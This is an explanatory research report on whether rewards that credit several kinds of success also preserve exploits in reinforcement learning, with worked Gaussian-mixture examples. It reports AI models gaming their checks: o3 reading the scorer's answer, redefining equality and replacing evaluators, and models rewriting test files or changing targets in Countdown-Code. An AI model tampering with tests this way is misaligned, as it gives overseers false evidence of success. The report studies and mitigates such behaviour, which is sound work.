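# Do rewards that recognise several kinds of success also preserve exploits?

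## What it means for a reward to recognise several kinds of success

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour. The score is called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many tasks have more than one good solution. For example, a robot can carry a cup round either side of a table. Some training schemes therefore use a reward that recognises several kinds of success, so that each good solution earns credit. But if the reward also recognises an exploit, which is behaviour that earns credit without completing the task, a scheme that preserves the good solutions may preserve the exploit too.

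### Policies, rewards and verifiers

Researchers call the system being trained the policy. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution. A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and the user sees one response drawn from that distribution. Training moves probability from some responses to others but rarely removes a kind of response entirely.

When a program can check the answer, models are usually trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes RLVR as the standard approach to post-training, the stage after a model's general training on text. A verifier compares the response with a known solution, or runs the response's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training maximises the average reward, which with a 0/1 score is the probability that the verifier accepts a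 response. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact, but for code this seems overstated. A program may pass the available tests and still fail on inputs they leave out, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

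### Specification gaming and hackable rewards

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their best-known example, a robot arm was rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Work on language models more often uses the term "reward hacking", and a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists several other names for the same or related ideas. This report uses the two terms interchangeably.

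An exploit is a solution that earns the reward but that the task's designer would reject. A legitimate alternative is a less common solution that does achieve the intended task. Neither definition depends on the agent's intentions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" only for cases with evidence of deliberate exploitation, and separates these from passes that a weak verifier grants by mistake. That distinction is sensible for assessing an agent's conduct, but it matters less for training, because both kinds of pass earn the same reward.

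Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains a π and a π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

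If J₁ is the proxy reward used in training and J₂ is the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, then moving from π to π′ raises the training score but makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The two rewards rank these outcomes in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is no longer hackable, because leaving out one room can create ties but can't reverse the order of two outcomes.

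The problem goes away only for a robot that follows a fixed plan. Skalse and colleagues proved that once the set of policies includes every way of randomising, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. In the two-room example, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. For finite sets of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward do exist, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the original theorem needed one more condition to exclude a degenerate case. A language model draws its responses at random,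 so the result for randomised policies is more relevant to it.

The theorem is less worrying than it might seem. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which is not a concern. A hackable reward also need not lead to any hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more lenient test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The test applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves less true reward than the reference policy.

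A verifier meets the strict definition of hackability if it accepts even one exploit, provided the policy can be any distribution over responses. Here the proxy is the probability of acceptance and the true reward is the probability of a correct response. A policy that answers correctly half the time and fails the check otherwise scores 0.5 on both measures, while a policy that always returns the exploit scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on correctness. Meeting the definition shows only that training could go wrong. How much of the exploit training actually produces depends on what the reward compares behaviour with.

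### What the reward compares behaviour with

This report uses "reward reference" as a working label for whatever a training scheme scores new behaviour against, because the name varies between research areas. It has five main forms.

The most literal way to recognise several kinds of success is to store examples of them. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose storing the final camera images of successful demonstrations as numerical vectors. A new attempt scores exp(−d/τ), where d is its average squared distance from the k nearest stored vectors and τ sets how fast the score drops with distance. They designed the store to hold several acceptable outcomes, such as different final positions of an object, rather than merge them into one prototype. They have not yet improved a robot this way, but *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*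 (2025) found that closeness to the nearest expert example gives a competitive learning signal on several benchmark tasks.

A scheme can also score behaviour with a density, a smooth function fitted to examples that is high where they are common. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) fits a function of roughly this kind to an expert's movements through a maze and holds it fixed while the policy trains. *FMP* (2026) fits a generative model to recordings of human motion. The model then turns a humanoid robot's movement into a similar but more human one, and the robot earns reward for tracking it.

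In RLVR the reference is the verifier's accepted set, meaning all the responses the verifier would pass. A test suite defines this set only implicitly, and the set can easily contain responses that the suite's author never thought of.

Some methods learn directly from a set of demonstrations, without a separate reward. The simplest, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

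The remaining form is a reference policy, usually the model before this round of training. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is the verifier's reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and swapping the two generally changes its value. The penalty discourages the policy from moving towards responses that were improbable under the starting model. If the starting model already produced some exploits, the penalty does not specifically discourage them.

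### What makes a reference multimodal

A mode is a cluster of solutions that succeed in broadly the same way, and a reference with several such clusters is multimodal. (The word does not refer here to combining text and images.) *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for demonstrations. For a given situation, a finite number of sets must together cover all the actions the expert might take, with a gap greater than zero between any two sets. Each set is one mode. The gap matters because a blend of two good actions may fall inside it and be a bad action.

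Such clusters are common in robotics. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) lists walking, dashing and turning as different reference motions for a humanoid that has to reach a target. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) uses a toy example whose reward has four equal peaks, one at each goal.

Distance is a poor guide for text or code, since two programs can look different and do the same thing. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with tasks whose verifier returns a mode label along with the pass. Two accepted responses belong to the same mode exactly when their labels match. The definition of a mode depends on the task. Each valid colouring is a separate mode in the graph-colouring problems, as is each route to the same answer in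 the arithmetic problems.

Ordinary verifiers don't label which kind of success an answer represents. The accepted set may contain a dozen clusters, but the reward is 1 on all of them, and d'Aliberti and colleagues note that the thousandth copy of a familiar answer gets the same reward as an answer the model has never given before. A reward can therefore recognise several kinds of success weakly, by accepting them all, or more strongly, by keeping track of which is which. Neither kind of recognition establishes that a cluster is good. Datres and colleagues call their clusters "valid", but that validity comes from an assumption about the expert rather than from the gaps between clusters.

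### Three modes in a coding task

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the verifier runs a test file stored beside the code. Of the responses that pass:

- 60% sort the list and take the middle element. This is mode A, the usual algorithm.
- 30% split the list around a chosen value, again and again, until they have isolated the middle element without sorting the whole list. This is mode B, unusual but correct.
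- 10% edit the test file so that it passes whatever the function returns. This is mode E, the exploit.

The percentages are invented, but the behaviour in E does occur among coding agents, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) categorises it as "test-oracle tampering".

Moya and colleagues split the accepted set the same way, into correct responses (A and B here) and exploits, which they call hacks. They assume, as the example does, that the verifier accepts every correct response. A real test suite might wrongly reject B, and efforts to preserve several modes would then not preserve it.

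Two quantities measure how common E is. The exploit share is the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits. The exploit rate is the fraction of all responses that are exploits, which equals the exploit share times the probability of acceptance. One can rise while the other falls, as a count over 1,000 responses at two points in training shows.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses | 200 | 900 |
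| Mode A | 120 | 558 |
| Mode B | 60 | 270 |
| Mode E | 20 | 72 |
| Exploit share | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 72 ÷ 900 = 8% |
| Exploit rate | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% | 72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2% |

The model now tampers with the tests more than three times as often as before, because it passes far more often by every route, yet anyone tracking only the share would report a small improvement. Moya and colleagues therefore aim their own correction at the rate. The share is still the better measure of how a training scheme divides acceptance among the modes, so both measures are necessary.

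### Protecting B, legitimising E, or both

Mode B earns full reward, but the reward doesn't require the policy to keep it. A model that always sorts the list scores 1, and so does a model that uses both algorithms. A reference that treats B as a separate kind of success might stop A from crowding B out, if the training method uses that distinction. We then need to know how the same arrangement would affect E.

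Recognising several modes may simply protect B. A scheme with a single mode centred on A would tend to treat anything far from A as failure, so it would reject the unusual algorithm along with the tampering. On this view, exploits come from faults in the verifier and have little to do with the number of modes.

Recognising several modes may instead legitimise E. Test-editing is a recognisable cluster of accepted responses, so the reference includes it like any other mode, and whatever keeps a rare mode from dying out also applies to it. D'Aliberti and colleagues, who want models to retain more modes, warn that "more verified modes are not inherently better", since a solution can pass the check and still be risky or costly.

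The remaining possibility is that they do both because the reference carries no information about which modes are honest solutions and which are exploits. Wang and colleagues describe reward functions as compressing many behaviours into a few scores, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. The compression that gives B the same credit as A also gives it to E, and every reward in the example would be the same if B were the exploit and E the honest solution. Moya and colleagues show this formally with a training objective that contains only the total probability of acceptance and no term for how that total divides between correct responses and exploits.

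The answer depends on whether B and E differ, for a reason connected with correctness, in something the training scheme can use, such as how common a mode is, how far it lies from the others or whether it meets some further condition.

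## How exploits get into the set of accepted solutions

A training scheme can preserve an exploit only if its reward reference contains one. A verifier's accepted set contains its exploits from the start, even if no model has yet produced them. A store of examples or a demonstration set has to be collected, and the obvious way to do that is to keep the runs that scored well, which can include exploits.

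It also matters whether models keep finding the same exploit. When they do, the exploit forms a cluster as tight as any honest method. If every exploit were different, they would be scattered thinly across the accepted set, and a scheme that looks for clusters would probably treat them as noise. Most documented exploits are repeatable, though ordinary bugs are an important exception.

### Early cases

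*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an example that DeepMind researchers had collected by 2020. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for picking up powerups drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Selecting the highest-scoring runs would have kept the circling, and because each lap is much like the last, those runs would have formed a very compact cluster.

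A simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk used a bug in the simulator to slide horizontally. Its score presumably depended on how far it travelled, so a reference built from its best runs would have included sliding as a separate way of moving, very different from walking.

In the third example, a simulated claw had to grasp a ball, and a human observer judged whether it had succeeded. The claw fooled the observer by hovering in front of the ball. Schaffer and colleagues' proposed store of final camera images would probably have grouped this fake with the genuine grasps, because the pictures look alike, so the exploit would not have formed its own cluster. Whether an exploit looks like a separate mode therefore depends partly on what the reference records.

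### Language models that tamper with the scoring

Language models that write code can attack the scoring program directly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. One task scored o3 on writing a fast program whose output had to match a known correct answer. The model's code searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation that the timer needed. On another occasion, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the correct answer came out true. In a programming-contest task, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported a perfect score.

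These scores did not train o3. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what the model learned in similar environments during training.

METR detected reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually tried it in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes ten more o3 runs on a task about speeding up a fine-tuning script, and an AI judge marked all ten as reward hacking. A reference built from o3's successes on a task like that might contain little besides the exploit.

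METR found the RE-Bench cases by picking out suspiciously high scores and then reading those runs. Building a reference from top-scoring runs also selects for high scores, but nobody reads the runs. The reference would therefore include the exploits that worked and leave out the many that METR saw fail. On the many HCAST tasks scored only 0 or 1, a successful exploit gets the same score as a legitimate solution.

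The problem persists in newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives the figure as 16%. This is an exploit share because it counts only runs that passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR handled the cheating attempts.

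### Answers that skip the intended work

A model can also exploit a verifier without tampering with it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that distinguished them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains in the problem. Instead of looking for a rule, some models listed each train's direction: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on.

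To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works under the new names, while a list of the old names fails. Two forms of list recurred. One stated the labels as bare facts, and the other wrote them in the syntax of a rule ("a train is eastbound if it has this car, or this car, or this car"), which makes the exploit look much more like a genuine answer.

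GPT-5 produced only 4 such answers in 1,000 tasks, but the smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. On the hardest 250 tasks, nano listed labels 184 times and found a genuine rule about 8 times. A reference built from its accepted answers to those tasks would therefore be about 96% exploits and 4% genuine rules.

Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR, because none of the models they classed as trained without it produced any. This evidence is limited, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, which did train with RLVR, produced no lists. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one against the original verifier and one against the check with renamed trains. For the copy trained against the original verifier, scores on the two checks rose together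 until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained against the check with renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

Sometimes an exploit produces a correct answer. SWE-bench Pro asks models to repair real software bugs whose fixes are often already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix rather than derived it in 63% of its successful runs. A reference that stored only the final code would contain a good repair and no sign of the lookup, while one that stored whole runs would include looking up the answer as another way to succeed.

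### Wrong answers that do not form a cluster

Coding exploits are varied as well as repeatable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts them into 54 kinds, including editing the tests, writing code for particular test cases and manipulating timeouts. Its examples are synthetic, so the catalogue indicates how many kinds are possible but not how common each one is.

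Ordinary bugs that slip past a weak test suite are less like modes. They are also common: Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang trained small models on short Python problems that came with about three tests each, then rescored the accepted programs on about a hundred further tests. For the main model, 2,821 accepted programs failed the further tests, and Zhang judged 47.57% of these to be genuinely wrong. (The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.)

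The wrong programs look like honest attempts. All 55 in the largest persistent group were different, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. The proportion of undeserved passes did not grow over 400 training steps, in sharp contrast to the train lists. But different programs can make the same mistake. Zhang found that the models mostly produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before training, so a reference that compared outputs might show one cluster where one that compared program text would show dozens of isolated points. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

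### Countdown-Code

In the cases so far, someone found the exploits after the fact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for tracing an exploit from a demonstration set into a trained model. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine the numbers it is given, using each exactly once, to reach a target.

The model works with two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` contains the function that checks the expression. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can cheat by changing the check so that it always passes or by changing the problem into one it can solve.

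The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned test file. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, and the researchers used it to measure behaviour rather than to train. Cheating is unusually easy in this set-up because the researchers ask the model to return both files and tell it that it will earn reward only if the test passes and the format is right. Many real systems protect their tests, but Khalifa and colleagues note that others have documented models tampering with tests in production training too.

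To make demonstrations, the researchers collected 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They then applied outcome filtering, the common practice of keeping only the attempts that pass the check. This left 15,599 attempts, of which about 1.2% (roughly 190) were exploits.

The filter discarded about 400 attempts, none of which were exploits, because an exploit by definition passes. Removing failed attempts also raises the share of exploits among those that remain. The increase was tiny here because about 97.5% of attempts passed. If the same 190 exploits had come from a teacher that passed only 20% of the time, they would have made up about 6% of the demonstrations. Hard tasks are therefore riskier for two reasons, since honest passes become rarer and models such as o4-mini have more occasion to cheat.

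### What the 1.2% did

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using RLVR alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the check. The other six got better at the actual task, even though they had the same loophole.

The researchers then took the models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on the filtered demonstrations before RLVR. Exploit rates were close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but several models were exploiting the check within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with exploit rates above 96%. Both also became worse at solving the problems honestly. Moya and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a simulation where correctness first rises with acceptance and later falls.

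The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why these models resisted, but they did not test this. A small exploit mode in the demonstrations is dangerous for some models, but it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced honest attempts in a set of 2,000 demonstrations with exploits until exploits made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set, then trained three small models on each version. In all three models, the exploit rate rose most slowly with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B still reached about 80% with every set. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off near 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B near 40%, while both reached about 45% to 52% with the 10% and 20% sets.

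In the earlier runs, Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 exploits among 15,599 demonstrations, but here it reached 80% after only 100 among 2,000. This suggests that the proportion of exploits matters more than their number, although the two experiments also differed in the amount of honest data. Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% in the earlier runs with no demonstrations, higher than after any of the three contaminated sets. For that model, mostly honest demonstrations may have helped despite the exploits among them.

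### More than one exploit mode

The models did not all cheat in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues examined two of them closely:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Demonstrations, then RLVR | RLVR only |
| Exploit rate, always taking the likeliest next token | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Exploit rate, sampling at random | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Exploits that override the check* | Almost 100% | 0% |
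| Exploits that shift the target* | 0% | 100% |

*Always taking the likeliest next token.

One problem gave the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. The 7B model failed to find a solution, rewrote the check to return true and submitted an empty expression. The 3B model reached 175 by adding and subtracting the numbers, then changed the target to 175.

The researchers conclude that the demonstrations taught a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, since o4-mini's own cheating included rewriting the check. But the two models differ in both size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

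The exploit in this environment has at least two modes, overridden checks and shifted targets. They involve different files and different edits, and one of them contains valid arithmetic. Removing every example of the overridden checks would still leave the shifted targets. Rogero describes something similar in a production setting. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions that agents were using to cheat, the agents tried other commands.

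The exploit changed form again on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems on which these models had not trained. The models wrote code that simply returned the expected answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues used an AI monitor to count such cases among the solutions that passed those tests. The share rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, the shares after training were lower, between 10% and 14%. The monitor agreed reasonably well with human annotators, but far from perfectly.

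### Removing exploits before training

If the reward can't filter out exploits, they have to be removed another way. Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to remove every exploit from the demonstrations, then repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Although the loophole was still open during training, the exploit rate stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition.

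They also tried leaving the exploits in the demonstrations and suppressing them later. Subtracting a penalty whenever the model tampered with a file brought the exploit rate below 20% and let honest performance recover. Telling the model not to modify the tests also suppressed exploits, but it reduced honest performance, which fell to zero under the stricter wording. In inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that it could use the loophole, then withdrew the instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated exploits at test time, although honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

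Filtering on the true reward is easy in an arithmetic game, where a program can check the answer exactly, but much harder elsewhere. Even for short Python programs, Zhang had to revise the rules for deciding which accepted answers were really wrong, and the estimated share of wrong answers fell from 68.84% to 47.57%. A careless filter would have thrown out a lot of acceptable code.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem with its own models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that a reward for a playful style also favoured responses that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Some of those responses went into the fine-tuning data for later models, which then used the words even more. When OpenAI searched the data, it found the same pattern with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

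## Scoring behaviour against one centre or several

An exploit that stays in the reward reference affects training only if new copies of it score well. Many schemes turn each response into a list of numbers, called features, and score it by how close these are to the features of earlier successes, without requiring an exact match. A scheme can measure closeness to the average success or to any one cluster of successes, and the same exploit can score very differently under each.

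In the median-finding task, suppose that a single feature places every accepted program on a line. Mode A (60% of the programs) is centred at 0, mode B (30%) at 4, and mode E, the exploit (10%), at 10. Each mode has a standard deviation of 1.

### Fitting a mixture

A mixture model describes data like these as several bell curves added together. Its density at a point x is

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

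where the sum runs over K components. N is the normal, or Gaussian, density with centre μₖ and covariance Σₖ, which on a single axis is just the variance. The weight wₖ is the proportion of the data that component k accounts for, so the weights add up to 1. In the example, K is 3 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Nobody tells the model which program came from which mode, so it has to estimate all of this from the feature values. The standard method, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

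1. For each data point, compute the probability that it belongs to each component. Naim and Gildea (2012), in *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*, write this as hₖ(x) = wₖN(x; μₖ, Σₖ) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼN(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ).
2. Re-estimate each component. Its new weight is the average of its membership probabilities, and its new centre and covariance are those of the data, with each point counted in proportion to its membership.

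A program at 2, midway between A and B, counts two-thirds towards A and one-third towards B, because A is twice as common.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Gaussian Mixtures Are Transcendental* (2015) notes that the EM updates never lower the likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the data. They can still stop at a poor solution. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proved that with three or more components, bad stopping points exist even when the clusters are equally common and far apart. The probability that EM reaches one from a random start approaches 1 as the number of components grows. A bad fit might put two components on A and use the third to cover both B and E, so careful initialisation matters.

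Someone also has to choose K, the number of components. Adding a component can always raise the likelihood, so the usual criteria penalise extra parameters. With ν free parameters and n data points, the Akaike criterion (AIC) is −2 log L + 2ν and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) is −2 log L + ν log n, where L is the likelihood and the lowest value is best. On one axis, each extra component adds three parameters. With 200 accepted programs, another component would improve the BIC only if it raised log L by more than about 8.

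These criteria are not very dependable. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, warn that on real data BIC tends to pick a large number of components, sometimes the largest number considered. Bhattacharya and McNicholas (2012), in *A LASSO-Penalized BIC for Mixture Model Selection*, say that with many features it often drastically underestimates the number. The parameter count may explain this underestimation. A component with an unrestricted covariance in 1,024 dimensions, a plausible size for a language model's internal state, has 525,825 free parameters.

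### What happens to very small clusters

Exploits are often rare when they first enter a reference, so it matters how a mixture handles small clusters. Celeux and colleagues fitted mixtures to measurements of an enzyme. Models with three and four components both fitted well, and their density curves were nearly identical. The fourth component had a weight of only 0.012 and covered the largest observations. It appeared under a prior assumption that favoured small components, while a different assumption split one of the large clusters instead. 0.012 also happens to be the share of exploits in the demonstrations that Khalifa and colleagues filtered by outcome. Whether a cluster of that size counts as a mode may depend more on the modeller's assumptions than on the data.

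EM finds a small cluster faster when it lies further from a larger one. Naim and Gildea simulated a cluster containing 2.5% of the data, four standard deviations from a much larger one. After 100 rounds, EM still put the small cluster's centre at about −0.5 instead of −5, and its weight at more than twice the true value. With the clusters eight standard deviations apart, EM found the correct values in 23 rounds. EM will therefore quickly give a rare exploit its own component if it looks nothing like an honest solution, but may take a long time to separate one that resembles an honest solution.

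A mixture can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting a component to a single data point. If the component's centre sits on that point and its variance shrinks towards zero, the likelihood grows without limit. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) reports that EM converges on such a solution extremely fast once it comes near. *Mixture-Models* (2024) calls the resulting clusters spurious because they have no real-life interpretation. In a reward reference, one lucky pass could become its own mode. Exploits may be especially prone to this, because a model that cheats by making a check return true might produce identical text each time, whereas honest programs vary. Setting a minimum variance prevents the collapse, but doesn't determine whether the cluster belongs in the reference.

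### Three ways to score a response

Once a scheme has a description of past successes, it can turn closeness into reward in several ways.

Scoring against one centre uses the mean m and standard deviation s of all the successes together. A response with value x scores exp(−z²/2), where z = (x − m)/s is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. With many features, the Mahalanobis distance replaces z and also allows for features that vary together.

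**Weighted mixture density.** Use p(x) itself as the score. A response does well if it lies in a region where successes are common.

The **best match to any component** is the highest value of exp(−z²/2) across the components, where z is calculated from each component's own centre and spread, and the weights are ignored. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters with a reward of this kind, comparing the character's pose, speed, hand and foot positions and balance with each of several motion clips and using the highest score as the reward. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the same principle to detecting unfamiliar images, scoring each by its distance from the closest known class.

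Some rewards fall between these. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* adds up its four peaks with equal weights, which is almost the same as best match when the peaks are far apart. Schaffer and colleagues' proposed store of camera images also resembles best match, but it averages over the k nearest examples. A mode with fewer than k stored examples would therefore lose reward, because the average would include examples from other modes.

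### The example under each rule

For the single-centre rule, the mean of the accepted programs is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2. Their variance is 1 within modes plus 9.96 between modes, so the standard deviation is about 3.3. The rule therefore scores a program at 2.2 highest, although there are few solutions there, between A and B. A is 0.7 standard deviations from the mean and B is 0.5, while E is 2.4 and looks like an outlier.

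The rule has penalised the exploit, as it should, but this result depends on where the exploit sits. If B and E swap positions, so that the exploit is at 4 and the unusual correct method is at 10, with everything else unchanged, the mean becomes 3.4 and the standard deviation 4.6. The exploit is then only 0.1 standard deviations from the mean, while the legitimate alternative is 1.4 away.

The table gives the scores for both layouts, with the weighted density divided by its value at A to make the columns easier to compare. It also includes a program at 7, which belongs to no mode.

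| Layout | Program | One centre | Weighted density | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A at 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | B at 4 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | E at 10 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| | No mode, at 7 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Swapped | A at 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | E at 4 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| | B at 10 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | No mode, at 7 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under the single-centre rule, scores depend only on position. In the swapped layout, a program that resembles nothing in the reference scores twice as much as B. The same problem arises when models reason in continuous internal states rather than words. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) found that reinforcing several correct reasoning paths together can produce an averaged state from which the model cannot continue correctly.

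The weighted density removes the effect of the swap and ranks B above E in both layouts, but only because B is more common. On Helff and colleagues' hardest train problems, most of GPT-5 nano's accepted answers were lists of labels. If the lists and the genuine rules had equal spread, a density fitted to those answers would score the lists 23 times as highly as the rules.

The assumption of equal spread also matters, because a tighter cluster has a taller peak. If the programs in E had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, E's relative score would rise from 0.17 to 0.83, above B's 0.50, even though E would be no more common.

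*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a more basic objection, that density depends on how the features measure behaviour. When an invertible change of features squeezes a region to a tenth of its width, the density there rises tenfold, although the data contain the same information. Squeezing the region around E this way would make the exploit the highest-scoring mode. The paper shows that invertible changes of features can reverse the ranking of points or give every point the same density, so even a perfectly estimated density can't define abnormality without further assumptions.

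Rarity is also a weaker deterrent than it seems. Wang (2026), in *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, proved that a distribution matching one component exactly has a KL divergence of at most −log wₖ from the whole mixture, where wₖ is the component's weight, however narrow the component. The divergence is at most 2.3 for a policy that produced only E, and at most 4.4 for one that produced only an exploit with a weight of 0.012.

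Best match gives both B and E full credit, wherever they lie and however rare they are. This does little harm when a person has chosen every component, such as the motion clips a character should imitate. It is much riskier when the components are whatever passed a verifier.

### When exploits really are outliers

The single-centre rule can be reasonable, because exploits sometimes lie far from ordinary behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. Miao and colleagues trained reward models to score responses using human preferences, while discarding information irrelevant to those preferences. They then fitted a single Gaussian to the reward models' internal representations of ordinary responses, written before reinforcement learning began. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4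 identified as reward hacking, such as padded or needlessly cautious answers, had much larger Mahalanobis distances from this Gaussian than normal responses did. Penalising that distance during reinforcement learning reduced the hacking.

The result depended strongly on the choice of space and distance. With ordinary Euclidean distance in the same space, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily. In the space of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. Miao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is specific to their kind of representation.

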